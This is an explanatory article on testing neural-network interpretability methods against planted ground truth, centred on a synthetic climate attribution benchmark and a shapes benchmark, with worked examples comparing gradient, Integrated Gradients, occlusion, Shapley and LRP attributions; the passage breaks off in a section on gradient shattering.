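# Planted ground truth as a test of interpretability methods, from climate science to language models

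## What it means to test an explanation against a known answer

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. No programmer writes the resulting rules, so interpretability methods try to recover them from the network. Some methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a single prediction, and others describe the computation between input and output.

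Checking the output of such a method is harder than producing it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew what mattered to a model would not need a method for estimating it. Testers can get around this by building a case whose correct answer they choose before applying any method. Such an answer is called planted ground truth, and an experiment that scores a method against it is a known-answer test. Climate scientists build these cases from formulas, while language-model researchers use small networks built for the purpose or larger models that they train to misbehave in a chosen way.

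### Terms

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. A network that classifies photographs turns pixels into thousands of activations, layer by layer, and then computes a score for "cat". Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, keeps a list of activations for each token, and revises those lists at every layer. It then uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for each possible next token. For example, "mat" might get a high probability after "the cat sat on the".

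An attribution is the share of an output that a method credits to an input, relative to a reference input called the baseline. A sensitivity is how much the output changes for a small change in one input, or the derivative with respect to that input. The two can rank inputs differently, even in a simple model. For f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 10, the sensitivities are 3 and 1, while the attributions relative to a baseline of zero are 3 and 10. It is therefore correct to rank x₁ higher by sensitivity and x₂ higher by attribution.

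In a language model, a feature is a property that the network represents in its activations, usually as a direction. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a particular computation. The review's example is a circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose the name Dursley is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "Mr D" appears later in the passage. One component has recorded that "urs" came after "D", and another uses that record to raise the probability of "urs".

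A model organism, a term from biology, is a model that researchers train to show a chosen behaviour so that they can test their methods on it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained one to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient in a medical question is a woman.

### Explanations that merely look right

We can't tell whether an explanation is correct just by showing it to someone who knows the subject, although that is the obvious way to judge it. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a cat. If a method highlights the ears, any human will find that sensible. But the network may have recognised the cat by something else, so a sensible-looking explanation is no evidence either way.

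Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that human judges can measure only plausibility, since judges who understood the model would not need the explanation. Even if people work better with explanations, that doesn't show the explanations are faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misdescribed the model's reasoning.

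There is experimental evidence that an explanation's appearance can mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image classifiers and progressively replaced their weights with random numbers, starting from the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so its attribution maps should change. Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. With two others, integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the pictured bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, although the signs of the values were scrambled. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Some of the failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020)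 add that edges catch people's attention, so a map full of edges looks right whatever the network did.

Methods for interpreting language models have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Another language model described each direction, and the researchers scored how well the description matched the text on which the direction was active. In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. Their descriptions could still be accurate, because a random network preserves some of the structure in its input, and its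 directions tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. So although a good score shows that a description fits a direction, it is poor evidence that the network learned anything.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects results of this kind and names them after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The randomised network is in effect the easiest known-answer test to set up, with the planted answer being that the network has learned nothing.

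Explanations are probably harder to judge when they are written in fluent English. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found a language model's account of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), on a technique that turns activations into sentences, gives the example of a model described as deciding to soften bad news. That description is easy to believe but could still be unfaithful.

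### What deletion measures

A deletion test replaces subjective judgment with a measurement. The tester overwrites the inputs that a method ranks highest, for instance with zeros or grey, and records how fast the network's performance falls. A steep fall counts in the method's favour. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that this only compares methods with each other. The steepest fall among five methods may be far from the steepest possible, and all five may have missed the inputs that mattered most.

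Even the comparison is unreliable, because overwriting removes information but also produces inputs unlike any the network saw in training. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in a standard collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on such images.

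Hooker and colleagues then tested the deletion test itself against a known answer. They generated data with sixteen inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and tried the worst possible ranking, with the twelve uninformative inputs on top. Accuracy dropped quickly as they deleted inputs from the top, as it would for a good ranking. When they retrained the model after deleting inputs, accuracy held until all twelve were gone. However, all sixteen inputs share a noise term, and the fitted model can use the twelve to subtract that noise from the four, so its output does depend on the twelve. The planted ground truth describes the data and does not necessarily describe the model.

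The choice of replacement value also partly determines which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than fifteen attribution methods by deletion on one image classifier and got different rankings with different replacements. The paper also proved that the problem exists for linear models, and the one-line model above shows why. Replacing x₂ with zero changes the output by 10, while replacing x₁ with zero changes it by 3, so the ranking by attribution wins. If random noise between 0 and 1 is added instead, the output changes by 1.5 on average for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so the ranking by sensitivity wins.

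To test a circuit, researchers use a counterpart of deletion. They keep the circuit, replace the signals from everything outside it, and measure how closely the output still matches that of the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automatic methods had found for four tasks in pretrained language models. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. In networks with a planted circuit, some altered circuits scored higher than the planted one. The paper's measure of behaviour also relies on replaced signals, so it does not show how the circuit works undisturbed. Still, two reasonable scores of this kind often disagree about which circuit is better, and without a known answer researchers have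 little basis for choosing between the scores.

### The steps of a known-answer test

A known-answer test has six steps: choose an answer, build it into a case, check that the case really contains it, run the method, score the output, and argue that the result carries over to networks whose answer nobody knows (the argument for transfer). A small experiment in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) includes nearly all of these steps.

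The answer they chose was the change in a network's output when one input drops by one step on a scale of a hundred. This choice strongly affects which methods can do well, because such a small step makes the correct answer almost a derivative. A method that computes sensitivities therefore starts with an advantage over one that computes attributions from a distant baseline.

To build the case they used three inputs between 0 and 1 and a rule: the label is "yes" when

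0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

They trained a small network on about four million examples of the rule. Little can go wrong in building a test case this simple, but more elaborate ones can pick up artefacts that make the answer unnaturally easy or hard to find. For example, training a language model on one narrow behaviour can leave a trace of the training subject in the model's activations, even on unrelated text. A method may find that trace without being good at finding behaviours.

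The next step is to check that the network has learned the planted answer, though designs differ in how much they depend on this. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues computed the correct answer by changing the inputs of the trained network, so the answer holds even for a network that predicts badly. They used the same approach on a time-series classifier that scored only 0.63 out of 1 on an accuracy measure. Mamalakis and colleagues took their answer from the formula used to generate the data, so they had to make sure that the network had learned the formula almost perfectly, and they generated a million samples to do so. If a network has not learned the planted answer, that answer is only the testers' opinion of what it should have learned, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against scoring faithfulness by such human expectations.

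The check has more parts for model organisms. Wang and colleagues measure how often the behaviour appears with and without its trigger, since a model that gives everybody the same diagnosis has not learned the planted bias. They also test whether the model has kept its general knowledge, its conversational ability, and its normal reasoning style and activation patterns. All eleven earlier works they surveyed reported how often the behaviour appeared, but only four fully reported general knowledge and none fully reported conversational quality.

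A method's score depends partly on its settings. On the time series, a popular attribution method called KernelSHAP scored 0.007 out of 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect that it did poorly because it treats each moment as independent, and perhaps also because they gave it only a small set of reference examples to save computing time. The score applies to KernelSHAP as they configured it. Testers can also make a method look better than it is, because they know the answer and can adjust the settings until the method finds it.

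Different measures of agreement with the known answer can rank the same method differently. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also tested methods on silhouettes of cartoon birds, where the correct answer was the effect of removing a wing, a beak or another part. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it, had the lowest score for overlap with the correct answer (0.293) and the highest for distinguishing relevant regions from irrelevant ones (0.932, where guessing gives 0.5). It highlighted the bird but divided the importance wrongly among its parts.

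A score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides one for probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a network's activations. Earlier researchers had trained probes on comparisons of numbers to tell true statements from false ones, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations and reported an accuracy of 0.97. A classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.49, so wording alone doesn't explain the probes' accuracy.

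A method that does well on one synthetic case may do poorly on another, even when both are by the same authors. The plain gradient scored 0.980 for overlap in the three-input case, against 0.642 for integrated gradients, but only 0.378 on the birds. Presumably this is partly because removing a wing is a much bigger change than moving an input by one notch. Real systems differ even more from the synthetic cases. For language models, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that how easily tools uncover a planted behaviour depends strongly on how the researchers trained the model to have it.

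### Three places to plant an answer

Testers can plant an answer in the function that generates the data, in the network's weights or activations, or in the network's behaviour.

With a planted function, the correct attributions follow from a formula. Mamalakis and colleagues made their synthetic climate variable a sum of contributions, one from each of 458 points on the globe, so the correct attribution for each point is its term in the sum. The network still learns by ordinary training, which makes the case more natural. But the testers do not know exactly what it learned, and they know nothing about how it computes the sum internally, so they could not check a description of its circuits against a known answer.

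Researchers can create a known answer by planting it in a network's weights. Tracr, a compiler, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so each part of the program has a known place in the network. The resulting weights look unlike those of trained networks, so InterpBench, a collection of test networks, uses weights retrained towards more natural values while keeping the circuit in place, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes. Researchers can also generate activations directly, without a network, as sums of feature directions that they have chosen. In both designs, researchers know the internal structure, but not whether networks that learn from ordinary text compute in such tidy pieces or store their features in the way the generator assumes.

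Researchers can plant a behaviour in a full-sized language model, but this fixes only what the model does, not how it does it. The model organism that favours rheumatoid arthritis for women might link the word "woman" directly to the diagnosis, or it might give more weight to joint pain when the patient is female. Either mechanism would pass the same behavioural check. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. Researchers can therefore use a model organism to score an auditor's report that "this model is biased towards one diagnosis in women", but not a report of which circuit is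 responsible, because nobody planted the circuit.

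## A climate benchmark whose correct attributions follow from its formula

Climate scientists train neural networks to predict the climate of one region from sea-surface temperatures around the world. They then use attribution maps to see which parts of the ocean a prediction depended on, partly in the hope of learning about the climate itself. Mamalakis and colleagues built a synthetic version of this problem in which a formula determines the correct map for every prediction. They released the inputs, outputs and true attributions as the *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset* (2022), so anyone can train another model and test other methods.

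### The maps and the formula

Each input is a map of temperature anomalies, which are departures from the usual temperature for the time of year. The map has 458 ocean cells on a coarse grid of 10 by 10 degrees. Mamalakis and colleagues drew a million maps, far more than climate scientists usually have, from a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero. They copied the correlations between cells from monthly observations, so a warm cell tends to have warm neighbours, as in the real ocean.

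The output is a sum with one term for each cell:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each Cᵢ is piecewise linear, with six straight segments that meet at five break points, one of them always at zero. The segments' slopes are drawn at random, again using the observed correlations, so neighbouring cells affect the output in similar ways. Because of the break at zero, warming a cell can have a stronger or weaker effect than cooling it. Real climate has similar asymmetries, for instance between El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cold phases of an oscillation in the tropical Pacific.

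Every Cᵢ also satisfies Cᵢ(0) = 0, so an ocean at its average temperature produces an output of zero. With that ocean as the baseline, the correct attribution for cell i is Cᵢ(xᵢ), however nonlinear the functions are. This requires that no cell change the effect of another, which is probably untrue of the real climate.

A version with three cells is small enough to work out by hand. Let C₁ have slope 1 up to x₁ = 1 and slope 3 above it, let C₂(x₂) = −2x₂, and let C₃(x₃) = 0.5x₃. For the input (2, 1, −2), the first cell contributes 1 between 0 and 1 and 3 between 1 and 2, for a total of 4. The second contributes −2 and the third −1, so the output is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1.

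### The network

The methods under test explain networks, so Mamalakis and colleagues trained one to reproduce F. It has six hidden layers, with 512 units in the first and 16 in the last, and every cell feeds every unit of the first layer. The units are ReLUs, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero, so the network, like F, is piecewise linear. They trained it on 900,000 of the maps and tested it on the other 100,000.

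On the test maps, the network explained just over 99 percent of the variance in the output (R²). A linear regression explained 65 percent, so the formula's nonlinearity matters a good deal.

The test requires this close fit because a correct explanation of a poorly fitted network could be counted as an error. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) sets the same condition for a later benchmark with images of shapes, where the network misclassified fewer than 1 percent of the test images.

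### The methods

Write G for the function that the trained network computes, and Rᵢ for the value that a method gives to cell i.

**Gradient** gives the sensitivity to each input:

Rᵢ = ∂G/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x.

If the network had learned the three-cell formula perfectly, Gradient would give 3, −2 and 0.5. The third value has the opposite sign to the true contribution. Warming the third cell would raise the output, but the cell is colder than average, so it lowers the output.

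**Smooth Gradient** averages the derivative over m copies of the input with random noise eⱼ added:

Rᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ ∂G/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x + eⱼ.

Averaging makes the estimate depend less on the exact point where it is taken, but the result is still a sensitivity. With standard normal noise, about 84 percent of the copies have x₁ above the break point, and the first cell's value is about 2.7.

**Input×Gradient** multiplies the derivative by the input:

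Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂G/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x.

This is an attribution, and the third cell now gets the correct −1. But the first cell gets 2 × 3 = 6 instead of 4, because the method applies the slope at x₁ = 2 to the whole distance from zero. The error can be worse. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input, x, goes from 0 to 1, and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so Input×Gradient attributes none of the output to x, even though all of it is due to x.

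**Integrated Gradients**, which the same paper introduced, avoids this by averaging the derivative along the straight line from a baseline b to the input:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative evaluated at b + α(x − b).

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 evaluations. In the worked example, the first cell's value goes from 0 to 2, and the slope is 1 for half of that distance and 3 for the other half. The average slope is therefore 2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in the cell's value gives the correct attribution, 4.

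**Occlusion-1** resets one cell at a time to zero and records the change in output:

Rᵢ = G(x) − G(x with xᵢ set to 0).

Setting only the first cell to zero lowers the output from 1 to −3, so its attribution is 4. Setting only the second to zero raises the output to 3, so its attribution is −2. Setting only the third to zero raises the output to 2, so its attribution is −1.

The attributions of Integrated Gradients always add up to G(x) − G(b), a property called completeness. Here that difference is 1, but the attributions of Input×Gradient add up to 3, so a user could tell that something was wrong without knowing the true contributions. Passing this check doesn't show that a map is correct, since it can have the right total and still divide it wrongly among the cells.

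**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint cost among several players. Here the players are the d inputs. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in a set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The Shapley value of input i is the average change in v when i joins a set:

Rᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

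The weights correspond to adding the inputs one at a time in a random order. With 458 cells, the sets are far too numerous to evaluate individually, so methods such as KernelSHAP estimate the average from a sample. Mamalakis and colleagues did not include Shapley values in this first benchmark, but later work on the same design included them.

### Why three methods are exact on an additive function

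Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values recovered the correct attributions in the example, or would have, for a reason that holds for every additive function. Suppose G is exactly F and the baseline is zero.

Occlusion subtracts two sums that differ in a single term. All the others cancel, which leaves

Rᵢ = Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(0) = Cᵢ(xᵢ).

For Integrated Gradients, the derivative of F with respect to xᵢ is just the slope of Cᵢ, and it does not depend on the other cells. The integral therefore reduces to one dimension:

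Rᵢ = xᵢ ∫₀¹ Cᵢ′(αxᵢ) dα = Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(0) = Cᵢ(xᵢ).

The slope is undefined at the break points, but each cell has only five and they do not affect the integral.

The Shapley value of cell i is the average change in the output when cell i is added to a set S of other cells. That change is Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(0) for every S, so the average has the same value. Because Cᵢ(0) is zero, this again gives Rᵢ = Cᵢ(xᵢ).

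Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, connect Occlusion-1 with Integrated Gradients. Both methods multiply the input by an average slope, but Occlusion-1 averages while moving one input and holding the others still, whereas Integrated Gradients moves all of them together. In an additive function, the slope for one input doesn't depend on the others, so the two averages are equal. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, state that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are also equal for additive functions, and this holds for any baseline the two share.

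Input×Gradient has no such guarantee. It is exact when Cᵢ is a straight line from zero to xᵢ, as in the second and third cells of the example, but it is generally wrong when Cᵢ has a break point between zero and xᵢ.

The result for Shapley values depends on how a method represents a missing input. The version above, called baseline Shapley, replaces it with a fixed baseline value. Another version averages over baselines drawn from the data, and for an additive function it gives Cᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of Cᵢ. If x₁ in the worked example has a standard normal distribution, the first cell's attribution is about 3.83 instead of 4. A tester who overlooked this would mistake the difference between the two definitions for an error in the method.

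A third version averages the output over the cases in the data that agree with the input on the members of S, which causes more trouble when inputs are correlated. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, apply it to the function y² in a dataset with a second input x. In that dataset, x equals 5 only in the rare case when y equals 5, so learning that x is 5 reveals that y is 5. The method gives each input 11.25, half of the total, although the function does not depend on x. Neighbouring ocean cells are strongly correlated, so this version could credit cells that do not affect F.

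### What the methods scored

Mamalakis and colleagues scored each attribution map by its correlation with the true one across the 458 cells, then averaged the scores over the 100,000 test maps. Correlation compares the patterns and ignores overall scale.

| Method | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Mean correlation in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | near 0 |
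| Smooth Gradient | about 2.7 | −2 | 0.5 | near 0 |
| Input×Gradient | 6 | −2 | −1 | about 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | −2 | −1 | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion-1 | 4 | −2 | −1 | about 0.8 |
| LRP-z | needs a network | needs a network | needs a network | about 0.8 |

The columns for the cells show each method's results on the three-cell formula itself, and the last column shows results for the trained network. LRP-z works backwards through a network's layers, so it cannot be applied to a formula alone.

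In one test map, the eastern tropical and southern Pacific truly raised the output and the tropical Atlantic lowered it. The Gradient method showed the reverse in both places, and its correlation with the true attributions was −0.08. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient reproduced both regions, with correlations of about 0.8.

Even the exact derivative of F would score close to zero, so Gradient's near-zero scores do not mean that it computes sensitivities badly. If F were linear, reversing the sign of every anomaly in a map would reverse the sign of every contribution but leave every slope unchanged, so the correlation between slopes and contributions would change sign too. A map and its reverse are equally likely in this benchmark, so these correlations would average out to zero. The benchmark's F is nonlinear, so the cancellation is only approximate. The gradient is still the right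 tool for finding where a little extra warming would matter most.

The four methods that scored about 0.8 are also not fully independent. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-z is equivalent to Input×Gradient in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, as in this one, so the LRP-z score adds no separate evidence. The equivalence does not hold in networks with some other kinds of unit, where they found that the LRP rule failed to give meaningful maps.

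### How one propagation rule mixes up signs

LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. In the LRP-z rule, unit i in one layer receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

from the units j in the next. Here zᵢⱼ is the signal that i sends to j, its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, and zⱼ is everything that j receives, including a constant. When positive and negative signals nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the shares can become enormous.

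A second rule prevents this by treating positive and negative signals separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ.

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative signals and their totals. The benchmark uses the common choice of α = 1 and β = 0, which discards the negative signals.

With this choice every fraction is zero or positive, so each cell gets either zero or the same sign as the prediction. When the network predicts a positive value, the map cannot show any cell as lowering it. The rule did not leave such cells out either. In the test map described above, it marked the whole Atlantic as a positive contributor, although the true contribution there was negative.

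A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how this can happen. Let the hidden units be

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 5x₂) and h₂ = max(0, 3x₁),

and let the output be h₁ − h₂. For the input (1, 1) the hidden units are 6 and 3, and the output is 3. The first input adds 1 through h₁ and subtracts 3 through h₂, so its contribution is −2. The second contributes 5. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 sees that h₂ lowers the output and drops it, so the full 3 goes to h₁. It then divides the 3 in proportion to the signals into h₁, which are 1 and 5. The first input receives +0.5.

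So the rule counts the routes by which an input raises the output and ignores those by which it lowers it. In a large network, almost every influential input will have some route that raises the output. A linear model has only one route for each input, so the problem should disappear there. Mamalakis and colleagues did find that the rule picked out only the positive contributors when they applied it to a linear model.

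They also checked that the Atlantic was not an exception. Across the test maps, the rule's output correlated better with the absolute size of the true contributions than with the positive contributions alone. Even so, its correlation with absolute size was only 0.58 on the example map. Another method, Deep Taylor Decomposition, gave similar maps, but it gives none when the prediction is negative.

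### What the gap between 0.8 and 1 measures

A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variance in the true map unexplained. Integrated Gradients and occlusion, two of the methods that scored 0.8, are exact on F, so their shortfall must come from the difference between F and G, apart from small numerical errors.

The linear regression is a clear example of this. Ancona and colleagues showed that Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all agree on a linear model, where each input's contribution is its coefficient times its value. The explanation of the regression is therefore exact. Its average correlation with the true attributions was still only about 0.55, entirely because the regression approximates F poorly.

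It is less obvious how a network with an R² of 99 percent can leave such a large gap. If the cells varied independently and the network were itself additive, the variances of its errors in the separate Cᵢ would add up to the variance of its total error, which is only 1 percent of the variance of F. Its contributions would then match the true ones almost perfectly.

Correlation between cells removes that guarantee. Suppose F = 2x₁, but a network learns x₁ + x₂, where both temperatures have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The network's error is x₁ − x₂, which has a variance of 0.02, while F has a variance of 4, so R² is 99.5 percent. But half of the network's output depends on x₂, which does not appear in F. Integrated Gradients would correctly attribute that half to x₂, and the benchmark would score the attribution as an error.

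Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, used 360 networks to test how correlated features affect attributions. They kept the additive design, with 460 cells, and made nine versions of the data by progressively strengthening the observed correlations. For each version, they trained ten networks, with different random starting weights, at each of four training set sizes: 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps. They then compared the attributions from Gradient, Input×Gradient and KernelSHAP with the true ones. They also tried LIME but left it out of the analysis because its attributions showed practically no agreement with the truth.

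Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement, although the researchers had expected it to. With 1,000 maps, the average rose at first as correlation increased, perhaps because smoother maps made F easier to learn. But agreement also varied more between maps, and for some it was much lower than for any map with weaker correlation. With a million maps, this problem largely disappeared, and agreement was consistently high at every level of correlation, though not perfect.

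Krell and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different functions, and that the methods described those functions more or less accurately. One of their reasons is that two measures of faithfulness stayed roughly level as the correlation rose. Both measures replace some cells with other values and compare the change in the network's output with the attributions. These results give the conclusion modest support, because both measures closely resemble the deletion test and share its weaknesses.

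Their experiment with blocks of cells is more informative. Adding up the KernelSHAP values within blocks of 2 by 2 cells substantially improved the agreement with the truth. This is expected if networks swap credit between neighbours, as in the two-cell example, because a swap inside a block leaves the block's total unchanged. Running KernelSHAP on whole blocks gave nearly the same results as adding up the single-cell values, which they take as further evidence that correlation had not distorted the method's results. However, the two calculations must agree for any additive function, so a network that had learned something close to F would pass this check in any case.

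When the ten retrained networks produced similar maps, those maps also tended to match the true one. A climate scientist working with real data has no true map, but can retrain a network several times and distrust a map that changes each time. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks trained on the same data could share a mistake.

A fitted network can also depart from F by making inputs interact. Feng and colleagues fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 noisy samples of an additive function of five independent inputs. Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley give identical attributions for the function itself. Their attributions for the fitted networks differed only slightly, so in that case at least, the networks had learned something nearly additive.

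Input×Gradient's score is harder to interpret because the method would make errors even if the network were a perfect copy of F. Its 0.8 reflects both those errors and the network's own. It matched Integrated Gradients in this benchmark, but that does not mean it describes the network as accurately. The published version of the benchmark paper adds the caution that all four of the best methods might do less well with other networks or where inputs interact.

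How much the gap matters depends on what a user wants to learn. Someone studying the climate wants to know about F, so the network's errors and the method's errors are equally harmful, and 0.8 is a fair estimate of how well the whole procedure works on this kind of problem with a million samples. If the user instead wants to know what the network relies on, which is a question about G, the score probably understates how well Integrated Gradients and occlusion work.

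Testers who care about the second question can remove the gap by choosing a model whose contributions they can read off directly. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) trained additive models, which are sums of separate parts that each use only some of the inputs. The output of each part is its true contribution, whether or not the model predicts well. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of contributions point in the same direction. SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on three tabular datasets after they corrected for its use of average data as a baseline, which is close to what the algebra predicts. LIME's error on the same models ranged from 0.062 to 0.949, and a badly fitted network could not be the cause.

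*XAI-Units* (2025) uses hand-built models as well as synthetic data, which isolates the interpretability method's own errors. It doesn't measure how differently a trained network and the system it imitates use their inputs, and that difference seems to have been the larger source of error in the climate benchmark.

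## How a second benchmark changed the ranking of methods

The additive benchmark tested fully connected networks on a sum. In 2022 the same three researchers built a second benchmark for convolutional networks, which scientists use to find shapes such as clouds and weather fronts in images. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* reports that three of the methods that had scored about 0.8 on the ocean maps scored 0.5 to 0.6 on the second benchmark. The best score went to a rule that could not have stood out in the first benchmark.

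### Circles and squares

Each image is 65 by 65 pixels and contains circular and square frames, which are random in number, size and position and never overlap. A pixel is 1 if it belongs to a frame and 0 otherwise. The network classifies the image by which shape covers more pixels.

For the class "squares cover more", the planted answer is 1 for every pixel of a square, −1 for every pixel of a circle and 0 for the background, with a blank image as the baseline. These values sum to the squares' area minus the circles' area, so the sign of the total gives the correct class.

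The paper treats this as another additive function, but in the ocean benchmark a cell's contribution depended only on its own value. Here every frame pixel has the value 1, and whether it counts for or against a class depends on the pixels around it. The proofs that Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values are exact therefore don't apply. The planted answer is also partly a convention, because it gives all pixels of a frame equal credit. A network that recognised squares by their corners could classify every image correctly, but an accurate map of it would lose points for giving corner pixels more credit.

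A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it can recognise a shape wherever it appears. This one has three convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch, and then three fully connected layers. The researchers trained it on 450,000 images. Its accuracy on another 50,000 was just above 99 percent.

The second benchmark compared twelve methods, including several that the previous section did not cover. Deep SHAP estimates Shapley values for small parts of the network and passes them back layer by layer. PatternAttribution uses the training data to estimate which part of each signal carries information about the output, and credits only that part. LRP-comp combines the two propagation rules from the first benchmark, using LRP-z in the fully connected layers and the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 (LRP-α1β0)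 in the convolutional layers. LRP-comp/flat does the same but divides credit evenly in the lowest layers, which gives a coarser map.

In the handful of images shown, LRP-comp had correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 with the planted answer. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP had correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, and LRP-α1β0 had only 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers also report, without giving numbers, that LRP-comp was consistently best and LRP-α1β0 consistently worst across many images.

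A score of 0.1 to 0.2 is poor because a copy of the image can achieve it. In one example, where two squares cover 270 pixels and a circle covers 180, a "map" that copied the image, giving every frame pixel the same credit, would have a correlation of 0.19 with the planted answer. In another, where the squares cover 255 pixels and a circle covers 342, the copy would score 0.14. LRP-α1β0 did about as well as these copies. As on the ocean maps, it gave everything it highlighted the same sign, so all the frames were positive for the chosen class and negative for the rejected one.

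LRP-comp preserves negative contributions because it applies LRP-z to the fully connected layers before applying LRP-α1β0 to the convolutional layers. Suppose that one unit at the top of the convolutional layers responds to squares and another to circles, and that LRP-z gives them +270 and −180. LRP-α1β0 keeps the sign of the unit it starts from, so it spreads the +270 over the squares and the −180 over the circle. If LRP-α1β0 had also handled the fully connected layers, the −180 would never have arisen. The network in the ocean benchmark had no convolutional layers, so LRP-comp would have given exactly the same maps as LRP-z there.

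### Gradient shattering

Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients mostly gave the frames the right signs, but their maps were speckled. The paper attributes the speckling partly to gradient shattering, the tendency of a deep network's gradient to vary almost randomly from one input to the next.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed the effect in networks with a single input and random weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced values of the input. Neighbouring values had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise.

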